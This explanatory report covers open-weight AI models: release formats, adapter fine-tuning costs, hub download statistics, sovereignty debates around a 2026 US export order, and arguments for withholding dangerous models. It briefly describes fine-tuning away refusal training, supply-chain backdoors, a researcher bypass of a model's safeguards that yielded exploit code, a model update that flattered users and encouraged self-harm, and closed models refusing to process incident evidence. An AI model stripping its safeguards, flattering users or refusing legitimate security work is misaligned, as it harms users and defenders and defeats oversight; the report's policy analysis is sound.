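# Openly released general-purpose AI models and the limits on their misuse

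## How open models are released, shared and adapted

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change without asking the developer, because its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, are public. General-purpose models matter most for policy. They can write, translate, program and answer questions, and other firms build them into their own products. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Nvidia publish open-weight models. Google and OpenAI sometimes do too, but both keep their strongest models closed. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or of licensed hosts, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API).

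People disagree about whether developers should publish model weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, but a fraudster can also run it without being monitored. Some people defend open release as a protection against dependence on a few companies or governments. Others want developers to withhold the most dangerous models, or would attach conditions to release and act against harmful uses. Much of this argument depends on what the files contain, who handles them after release and how much it costs to alter them.

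### What a release contains

The software that runs a language model turns the prompt into numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights in successive layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs trillions of word fragments through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to make the right continuation more probable. The result is a very large file of numbers that determine the model's output for any given input, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Finding those numbers accounts for most of the expense of making a model. Anyone who has the file and knows how the layers fit together has the working model, and doesn't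 need the training data or the developer's computers.

A typical release is a folder containing the model's weights, a configuration file that describes its layers, a tokenizer (the table that splits text into fragments), usually a licence, and a model card, a page on which the developer describes what the model can do and where it fails. The cards vary a great deal. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 models most downloaded as of January 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. They found a card for 498 of the models, at least one safety-specific field for 376, and an acceptable use policy, a list of uses the developer forbids, for only 106. The more heavily downloaded models were no better documented than the rest.

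Developers also try to build in safeguards, and where these are located matters a good deal once other people have the model's files. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

Most openly released models are not open source, although people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases against this definition and found that none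 included the data recipe. A public consortium in Switzerland, however, has published a national model with its weights, data and training code, and Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, shares its datasets and intermediate versions as well as its finished models. The OSI also forbids licences from excluding any field of use, so a model whose licence bans weapons work, for example, does not qualify.

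Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give two reasons for distinguishing "open source" from "open-weight". Without data and code, outsiders cannot reproduce a model or check how the developer made it, so "open source" overstates the transparency. But the weights matter most to somebody who wants to repurpose a model, so a release can be opaque to researchers and still give a misuser nearly everything they need. NTIA notes that developers can also choose intermediate arrangements, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers, or widening access in stages and watching for problems before going further.

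### From the training run to a product

Models with 70 billion weights (also called parameters) have been common for several years because they suit popular hardware. The company that trains such a model sees more of its development than anyone else will, including the data, the intermediate versions and the results of internal tests. Some of the training data may be text generated by other companies' models. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way, so people who later use or adapt the model cannot tell where its tendency to refuse certain requests came from.

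The company next uploads the folder to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models, usually Hugging Face. The hub's staff can see the files, the model card, the account that uploaded them and the download requests, but not what happens on the machines that download them. Companies can also release models without a hub. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls distribution.

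Download counts do not reliably show how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts any request to the address where the model files are stored. A bank that copies a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds one to the total, while an automated software test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds. Once downloaded, a model can run with no connection to its developer, which protects confidential data but also means the developer learns nothing about how the model is used.

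A small firm might train its copy of an open model further on Portuguese legal documents and upload the result, which is called a derivative model. The firm can name the parent model in a tag on the new model's card, and researchers rely on these tags to trace which models were derived from which. The firm has all the model's weights but not the original training data or the developer's unpublished tests. Someone else, perhaps a volunteer known only by a username, might then compress the legal model to fit on cheaper machines and upload that version.

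A hosting company may run this version on its own computers for paying customers, and a software firm may build it into an assistant for law offices. Depending on its contracts, the host can see the requests users send. The software firm knows who its customers are. A lawyer using the assistant sees the product's name but may not know which model it runs on. The original developer's choices still shape the answers, but it sees none of this activity unless it is also the host. Alibaba, for example, offers its Qwen models through its own cloud service as well as for download. With a closed model, the developer usually fills most of these roles itself, and any outside host works under its licence.

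### How people change a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A few thousand well-chosen examples may be enough to change the model's tone, format or behaviour on a narrow task. The simplest form lets every weight change, which takes a lot of memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores the weight, a more precise copy of it, the latest correction and running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs roughly 1,100 GB, or two servers with eight 80 GB processors each, before counting intermediate results.

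Running the model takes less memory. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each, so a 70-billion-weight model occupies about 140 GB. Quantization, the most common way to compress a model, rounds each weight to a coarser scale. At 4 bits, each weight has only 16 possible values (plus some shared scaling factors), and the same model shrinks to about 35 GB, usually with a modest loss of quality. Pruning, another method, removes weights that contribute little. Some models are compressed much further. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) includes a model of 27 billion weights compressed to 3.9 GB, little more than one bit per weight, which runs on a laptop.

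Low-rank adapters make the training cheap as well. Most weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Take one with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and call it W. It holds about 67 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may alter all of them. With an adapter, the person fine-tuning leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices instead: B, with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplied together they give a matrix of the same shape as W, and the adapted model uses

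W + BA

where the original used W. The thin matrices hold 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers between them, about 0.4% of 67 million. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. It confines the change to sixteen independent directions, which is enough for many adjustments of style and behaviour, though less dependable for teaching a model a large body of new facts.

Across a whole model, the saving is large enough to determine who can adapt it. If the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers with two such matrices in each, and all 160 matrices get an adapter, there are about 42 million numbers to train. They fit in an 84 MB file, compared with 140 GB for the original model. The training overhead of 16 bytes per number applies only to them, so it falls below 1 GB. The untouched weights still have to be in memory, but they can stay in their 4-bit form, which takes 35 GB. The whole job then fits on one 80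 GB processor, which anyone can rent by the hour.

A university group, a small company or a determined hobbyist can adapt an open model, while only well-funded laboratories can train a comparable one from scratch. NTIA expected the gap between the two costs to widen, and noted that cheap customisation lowers the barrier for harmful purposes as much as for useful ones. The largest models are harder to adapt. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the largest open model that Chinese laboratories released each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, 2.78 trillion weights take up about 1,400 GB. An individual can rent enough hardware for a model of that size, but not casually, and the work takes more skill.

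Models can be merged without any training, on an ordinary computer with enough memory. If two people have fine-tuned the same model, one for medicine and one for Spanish, a third person can average each pair of corresponding weights and often get a model with some of both abilities. The merged model descends from both fine-tuned models, so the lineage of open models forms a network rather than a simple tree.

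Distillation copies a model's behaviour without using its weights. Someone collects a large model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to give similar ones. The large model can be closed, because only its answers are needed. In early 2025 DeepSeek published small versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. Chae and colleagues note that these models are subject to both the MIT licence, a standard permissive one, and the licence of the original base model.

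### What the main hub holds

Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to its autumn survey, as reported in *中国模型领跑全球开源AI* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). It had 2.43 million at the start of the year. In September, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, the folders in which users keep models, datasets and small applications.

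Most of these models are rarely downloaded. According to the hub's summer survey, as reported by 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Better practice at a fairly small number of developers would therefore affect nearly all the widely downloaded models. But a derivative can do harm without being popular, and finding a harmful one among three million entries, most of them obscure, is hard.

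Raw download totals are also a poor guide to advanced models. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights make up 83% of all recorded downloads, and those with over 100 billion make up only 1%. Many of the small models do search, tagging or document processing inside other software. Lambert and Brand therefore track only about 1,500 mainstream language models, the ones people would recognise as general-purpose. Among these, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, downloads since November 2023 had reached 1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models.

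Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the Chinese lead. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 come from its August survey. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) cites the survey for the American companies, and *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) cites it for Qwen.

| Developer | Country | Mainstream language models, Nov 2023 to Mar 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Hugging Face's count for 2026, published in August |
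|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 942 million | 2,045 million |
| Meta | United States | 476 million (Llama) | 227 million |
| Google | United States | – | 418 million |

The columns measure different things. Lambert and Brand leave out many small specialised models and remove suspicious spikes from their older data, so their totals are lower. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, about 50% more than the hub recorded. Downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese hub ModelScope, might explain some of the difference. The leader is the same in every count, and that is probably all one should conclude from them.

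Qwen also leads in derivatives. The hub's summer survey, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models built on Qwen, growing by 180 to 210 a day, and 82,506 built on Google's models. By autumn the Qwen count was more than 170,000, about what that rate would produce. Alibaba claims over 300,000, which must rest on a broader definition. Among new derivatives of their mainstream models, Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 69% in February 2026 and Llama's at 11%, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Llama held its lead for less than two years, and Qwen's may not last either, because Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and the American start-up Thinking Machines all released new open models in autumn 2026. The best open models trail comparable closed ones by two to five months on the benchmarks in the hub's autumn survey.

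Much of what people download comes from independent developers rather than companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed the hub's download records back to June 2020. Drawing on that work, Hugging Face (2026) reports that industry's share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%. Many of these developers compress, adapt and pass on other people's models. The third-largest source of derivatives on the hub is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions. A user who wants a well-known model may well download a version made by a third party.

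### Why released models are hard to control

The same features that let a small firm adapt a model without permission make it hard for anyone to limit what others do with it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe several difficulties, including that nobody can recall a model after its release. They illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can delete its own upload and ask a hub to remove copies, which makes a model harder to find, but copies already on other people's disks keep working.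 NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent legal demands. A model that fits on a laptop can run without any such operator.

No single party can monitor all use of an open model. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns in their requests and close accounts that break the rules. With an open model, this work falls to whichever host or product company is running it, and someone who runs the model at home has no provider to do it.

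Filters outside the model work poorly against misuse for a similar reason. A developer can publish a good screening program alongside the weights, and honest firms may want it, but it runs on the user's computer, so the user can choose not to run it. Casper and colleagues say that releasing such filters is valuable, even though they are trivial to disable.

The remaining safeguards are trained into the weights, and users can undo them by changing the weights, which is called tampering. People have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to stop them refusing requests. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this laborious. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes that standard tests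 often failed to catch. The Portuguese legal firm could unknowingly publish a less safe model than the one it downloaded.

Long supply chains make it harder to work out who did what. Each person who modifies a model can introduce a fault or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and those who build on the result inherit it. The chains also cross borders. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the hub's summer survey, most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, in many cases compressed or converted to suit particular chips. When such a model causes harm, the fault may lie with the original laboratory, the firm that fine-tuned it, the volunteer who compressed it or the company that put it in a product. Researchers have little evidence of how often this happens,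 because download counts and voluntary tags do not record private copies or what people do with them.

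## The case for open models as independence from companies and foreign governments

Supporters of open release see the developer's loss of control over a published model as the main benefit. Once a hospital has the model file, for example, nobody can raise its price, withdraw it or stop outsiders from testing it. The Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*, an open letter to European Union leaders, summarises this idea: "closed systems create dependency, open systems create capacity." Mozilla coordinated the letter and more than 40 organisations co-signed it, according to Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI*.

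That line combines three arguments, and a person can accept one without the others. A start-up that fears high prices might be content with five competing closed providers, but a defence ministry outside the United States wouldn't be if all five were American. A researcher who wants to look inside a model needs its weights, regardless of how many providers there are or where they are based.

### Dependence on a few companies

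A firm that uses a closed model rents it from a provider, which sets the price, writes the rules of use, keeps the records and can change or retire the model. With an open model, the firm can run its own copy, or pay a hosting company to run it and move the model to another host if the price goes up.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to Washington that about 270 companies and organisations eventually signed, makes this case. The signatories write that customers want to control their own data and adapt models to their needs without becoming "locked into a single provider". They also expect lower costs, because a business can use a small specialised model for everyday tasks and pay for the most advanced one only when a problem needs it. They expect competition to spread beyond the developers to chips, cloud services and applications.

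Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also objects that the buyer of a closed model gives the provider business knowledge as well as money, because its prompts and corrections reveal that knowledge. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) cites a January 2026 case in which a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could do so because the conversations were on its servers. A company that runs an open model itself keeps such records in-house, though a court can still order it to hand them over.

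Small firms also fear that a few large ones will set the rules for everybody. In July 2026 nearly 200 American start-ups urged the Trump administration not to block Chinese open models. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, goes further. Its *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes talk of catastrophic AI risk as a strategy that large technology companies began, which lets them keep the most advanced systems, and the revenue, to themselves. Some companies may have that motive, but it isn't evidence about the risk, because a firm can profit from a warning that is correct.

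The argument depends on open models being good enough for most of what organisations do. Ferrari thinks they are, because a logistics firm doesn't need a model that can design rockets, and a smaller one trained on the firm's own data will do better at its work. Ferrari gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible for routine tasks because open models are only a short time behind the best closed ones. The customer also needs either a choice of competent hosts or staff who can run the model. Finally, somebody has to keep paying to train new models and then give them away, and customers have the least influence over this.

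### Dependence on foreign governments

Governments have a similar worry about depending on each other. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, define AI sovereignty as strategies that help a country make its own decisions about critical AI systems. They don't mean complete self-sufficiency, which they consider out of reach for almost any country. Governments want continuity for critical systems, a share of the economic value, models that fit local language and law, and a say in international rules. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a Stanford FSI memo on a workshop Stanford held with the Carnegie Endowment, suggests "AI agency" as a more accurate name.

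Open weights most directly help with continuity of service. If a government has a copy of a model, the computers to run it and people who can maintain it, nobody abroad can switch it off. This matters only if a cut-off is a real possibility and the open model can do the work that must continue during one. Until June 2026, the evidence that a cut-off was a real possibility came from other kinds of software. The French Council cites Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has lost access to American digital services under US sanctions.

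### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. It now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department treated online access as a kind of export, so the requirement covered every foreign customer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone,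 including Americans, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government did not publish the order, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but according to press reports cited in IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, some of the officials involved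 also came to regard the document that prompted the alarm as misleading.

Access returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after it became unavailable.

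In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious ways around their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

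European politicians across the spectrum took the episode as proof that Washington had a "kill switch". *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected their reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said other people can unplug infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, called the dependence something "we have always known, but never really felt". Participants in the Stanford workshop, held five days after the order, observed that foreign reaction centred on American control and hardly at all on the dangerous abilities that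 had prompted the order.

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, published an analysis that rejects the "kill switch" label and treats the episode as a security problem in need of better governance. The facts partly support this view, since Americans lost access too, the order concerned a suspected security flaw, and it lasted less than three weeks. But advocates of sovereignty are worried about the power itself, whatever the motive for using it. A decision in Washington cut off foreign users' access to a service without notice, and no foreign government had a say in when it returned.

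A government running an open model on its own machines would have been unaffected on June 12, but its model would have been weaker than Fable 5, which no open model matched. Renting an American model from a data centre in France would not have helped. According to the French Council, keeping computers and data on French soil may give France some leverage in negotiations, but it doesn't stop an American provider from switching off its service.

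### National models on open bases

Many governments have already acted on the sovereignty argument by adapting someone else's open model. A typical project fine-tunes the published weights on text in the national language and on examples of questions citizens and officials are likely to ask. The country can then run the adapted model on computers it chooses.

Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the researchers behind the Sovereign AI Index, gives counts from the Index up to January 2026. The Index, a database at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including 50 language models. Developers disclosed their approach for 40 of the language models. They built 17 from scratch and 19 from existing open models, and used both approaches for four. Some of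 the 23 projects that used open models had several bases, making 36 uses in total, and 35 of these were of models from just five families.

| Open base | Developer | Uses in national projects (Consensus Drift) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 | Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri, Chile's Latam-GPT |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 | Poland's PLLuM, Bulgaria's BgGPT, Denmark's Danish Foundation Models |
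| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 | – |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 | Singapore's SEA-LION, the UAE's K2-Think |
| Whisper | OpenAI, United States | 3 | – |

Poland, Bulgaria and Denmark all built at least partly on models from another EU country, which fits the idea of European independence. They are exceptions, since nearly two-thirds of the base models in the Index are American. PLLuM, which Poland announced in February 2025, was the last new European project to use Mistral. Newer European projects, such as Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM, more often train models from scratch. Qwen gained one project in each quarter of 2025, and three of the four were in countries that are close American partners.

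Of the 50 language-model projects, 43 have released their weights or say they will, so one country can build its national model on another's.

A country can keep the version of an open model it already has, but it cannot make Meta publish the next Llama. When the Index article came out, Meta had just declared its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba seemed to be moving away from open releases too. Both have since returned to releasing open models. The supply has continued so far, but the governments relying on it had no part in either company's decision.

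### A European "third stack"

Some Europeans want independence in more than models. The AI "stack" is everything an AI service needs, from minerals, chips and data centres up to the models and the applications built on them. American and Chinese companies dominate most of it. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) proposes that Europe lead in building another, with partners such as Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea.

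Under the plan, Europe would concentrate on the parts of the AI supply chain where it has an advantage, so that other countries need it about as much as it needs them. Its partners would fill some of the gaps, for example with Korean chips and Japanese chipmaking equipment. Even the United States doesn't make everything itself. It relies on Taiwanese factories for nearly all of Nvidia's chips, and those factories rely on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The plan's European supporters are seeking €300 billion over ten years, while the largest American technology companies planned to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025 alone.

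Open models would give such a coalition something to build on from the start. The Stanford workshop discussed a version in which middle-sized powers would combine open models with varied hardware and agree on common standards for buying and using AI, which would give them the combined purchasing power of a large market. ENS-PSL's *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) adds that a project needs a capable team, shared governance and a product strategy as well as a permissive licence. It recommends that the EU treat the Open Source Initiative's definition as a minimum for funding and reward developers who disclose more.

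The European Commission proposed part of this on June 3, 2026, nine days before the Anthropic order. Its package covers chips, cloud computing, AI and open source, and aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission estimated total investment at €422 billion over a decade but did not settle where the money would come from. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who founded a group promoting a European stack, called the package "very feeble".

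In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the Centre for Future Generations argues that EU public bodies, which spend around €2 trillion a year, should direct some of that money to European open-weight developers. It would not require officials to choose an open model when a closed one is clearly better, because poor public services would discredit the effort. It also warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

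The political problem may be harder. Each country in a coalition has reasons to let others bear the cost. The workshop participants also thought the US government might treat an independent stack as a security challenge and offer members separate deals to keep them out of the coalition.

### China's offer to other countries

China's government presents openness as something it offers the rest of the world. President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, by calling on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an apparent reference to American restrictions. He said that unequal access could create "new historical injustice".

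Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported the speech as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open models. The text of the speech is less specific and never calls open models themselves a public good. Xi said China is committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI". The examples he then gave were a United Nations resolution, plans for training and cooperation, and a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and announced cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

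The connection is still easy to make. In September 2025 Xi had said that AI as a whole should be an international public good (Cao, Tan and Deng, 2025, *Global cooperation in AI highlighted*). Alibaba, which had kept its strongest models closed since late 2025, said within days of the Shanghai speech that its next flagship would be open. Ferrari argues that China now promotes open models, along with training and technical support, directly to governments as a foundation for their national systems.

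Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published weights fit that description well, but the chips and electricity needed to run them do not, and for a poor country these may be the larger expense.

### Letting outsiders test the model

The developer of a closed model decides who may examine it and can change it between tests. A laboratory that has a model's weights can run the same version repeatedly, study its internal calculations and publish the results without the developer's permission. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded DeepSeek's weights and tested them on its own servers, so it did not have to send its questions to a company in China. It documented security weaknesses as well as censorship and manipulation built into the model.

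Outsiders can also scrutinise closed models seriously, but only if the developer invites them. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic let American and British government testers and several private organisations spend thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Open release gives the same opportunity to people the developer would never have invited, including critics and foreign regulators. The French Council fears that a turn against openness would end such independent audits.

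Open models share only part of the advantage of open-source software, where many readers of the code find and fix its faults. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. Testers can measure what a model does, but without the training data they often can't tell why. Finding a fault also doesn't fix it, and although the developer may publish a better version, older copies stay unchanged. Openness therefore adds to people's knowledge of a model more reliably than it fixes the copies already in use.

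### The letter of July 24, 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* combined all of these arguments when its signatories feared a ban. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI had presented Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A White House official accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Fable 5, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot had already denied such accusations. Reports suggested that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models.

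Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the letter public on July 24 in his first post on X. Open models, Huang wrote, "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty", as quoted in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The letter refers to American sovereignty, and its signatories want the United States to lead in open models. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They accept action against unlawful copying of closed models but oppose broad limits on distillation.

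They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that a developer loses control of a model once it is released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. (Hugging Face had just used a Chinese open model to help contain a break-in, after leading closed models refused to process the evidence.) Closed models can also be stolen or fail unnoticed, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

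The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they name no level of danger at which a developer should keep a model closed. Developers could still hold some models back under this standard if it includes harms that testers demonstrate before release. If the phrase means waiting until a model has caused harm in the world, it is difficult to reconcile with the signatories' admission that a release is hard to reverse.

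According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the list of signatories grew from 25 names on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral, to about 50 a day later, after OpenAI and Google had joined. By July 28 there were 77. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on August 2, by which time Amazon had also signed. Microsoft's later copy lists about 270.

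Many of the letter's signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them. Meta and Mistral publish them, and venture capital firms back start-ups that would otherwise pay for closed ones. Microsoft rents out computing power and tools for adapting models, and it owned about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025, as ProMarket notes, so it can earn money whichever kind of model its customers choose. OpenAI and Google earn most from closed models, which makes their signatures more surprising, but both also release open ones, and signing a general letter commits neither to releasing its best models. The number of signatories therefore adds little evidence for the letter's arguments, though these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

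Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Anthropic has commercial interests too, since it sells closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a statement from Anthropic (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. But he disagreed about safety, rejecting the assumption that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

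## The case for withholding the most dangerous models

Biology gives the clearest example of why Amodei disagrees with the letter. In the same Anthropic statement, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence takes years even when governments hurry, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines. If attack is that much faster than defence, giving attackers and defenders the same model helps the attackers more.

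The argument for withholding such a model has four steps. The first is the claim that a few abilities would let a small number of people do very great harm, because lack of expertise is part of what holds them back today. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The tests did not show that the models would provide such help.

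Nobody can recall a published model or correct every copy of it, and someone who has the weights can remove its safeguards. Kim (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Problem* that refusal training is not enough, because it teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. Most misusers wouldn't need the skill to undo this training themselves, because one capable team could do it and upload the result for everyone else.

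The conclusion is that a developer should not publish a model with such abilities, even if almost everyone would use it well. Many good uses don't by themselves justify releasing it if one misuse could kill a million people. But the conclusion also depends on two assumptions not stated in the steps. The expected harm has to outweigh the lost benefits, and withholding the model has to keep the ability from at least some of those who would misuse it. Most of the serious objections are to one of these assumptions.

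### How irreversibility changes the decision

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much that an open model can't be recalled. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit a month for two years, until something better replaced it. There is a 5% chance that it has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, in which case misuse would do 150 units of harm a month over the same period. Six more months of testing would show whether it has the ability.

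| Choice (invented numbers) | Result if the model is safe (95%) | Result if it is dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 240 | −3,360 | 60 |
| Wait six months, then publish only if safe | 180 | 0 | 171 |
| Publish now, and recall every copy after six months if dangerous | 240 | −840 | 186 |

The last row assumes that the developer could recall every copy, which is impossible with open weights. Publishing at once would then be the best choice, because a mistake would cause only six months of harm. Without recall, waiting is worth nearly three times as much as publishing now, although the model and the chance of danger are the same. A developer who waits can still choose whether to publish, and economists call the value of keeping that choice "option value". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can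 open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

Several changes to the assumptions reverse the answer:

- If the chance of danger is below about 1.8%, publishing now is better. At 1% it averages 204 units, against 178 for waiting.
- If the benefits are worth more than about 26 units a month instead of 10, the six lost months cost more than the danger avoided.
- If the tests teach the developer nothing, waiting only postpones the same gamble, and averages 45 units against 60. Testing doesn't have to be very good, though. Waiting pays if it catches a dangerous model more than about one time in eight, provided it never condemns a safe one.

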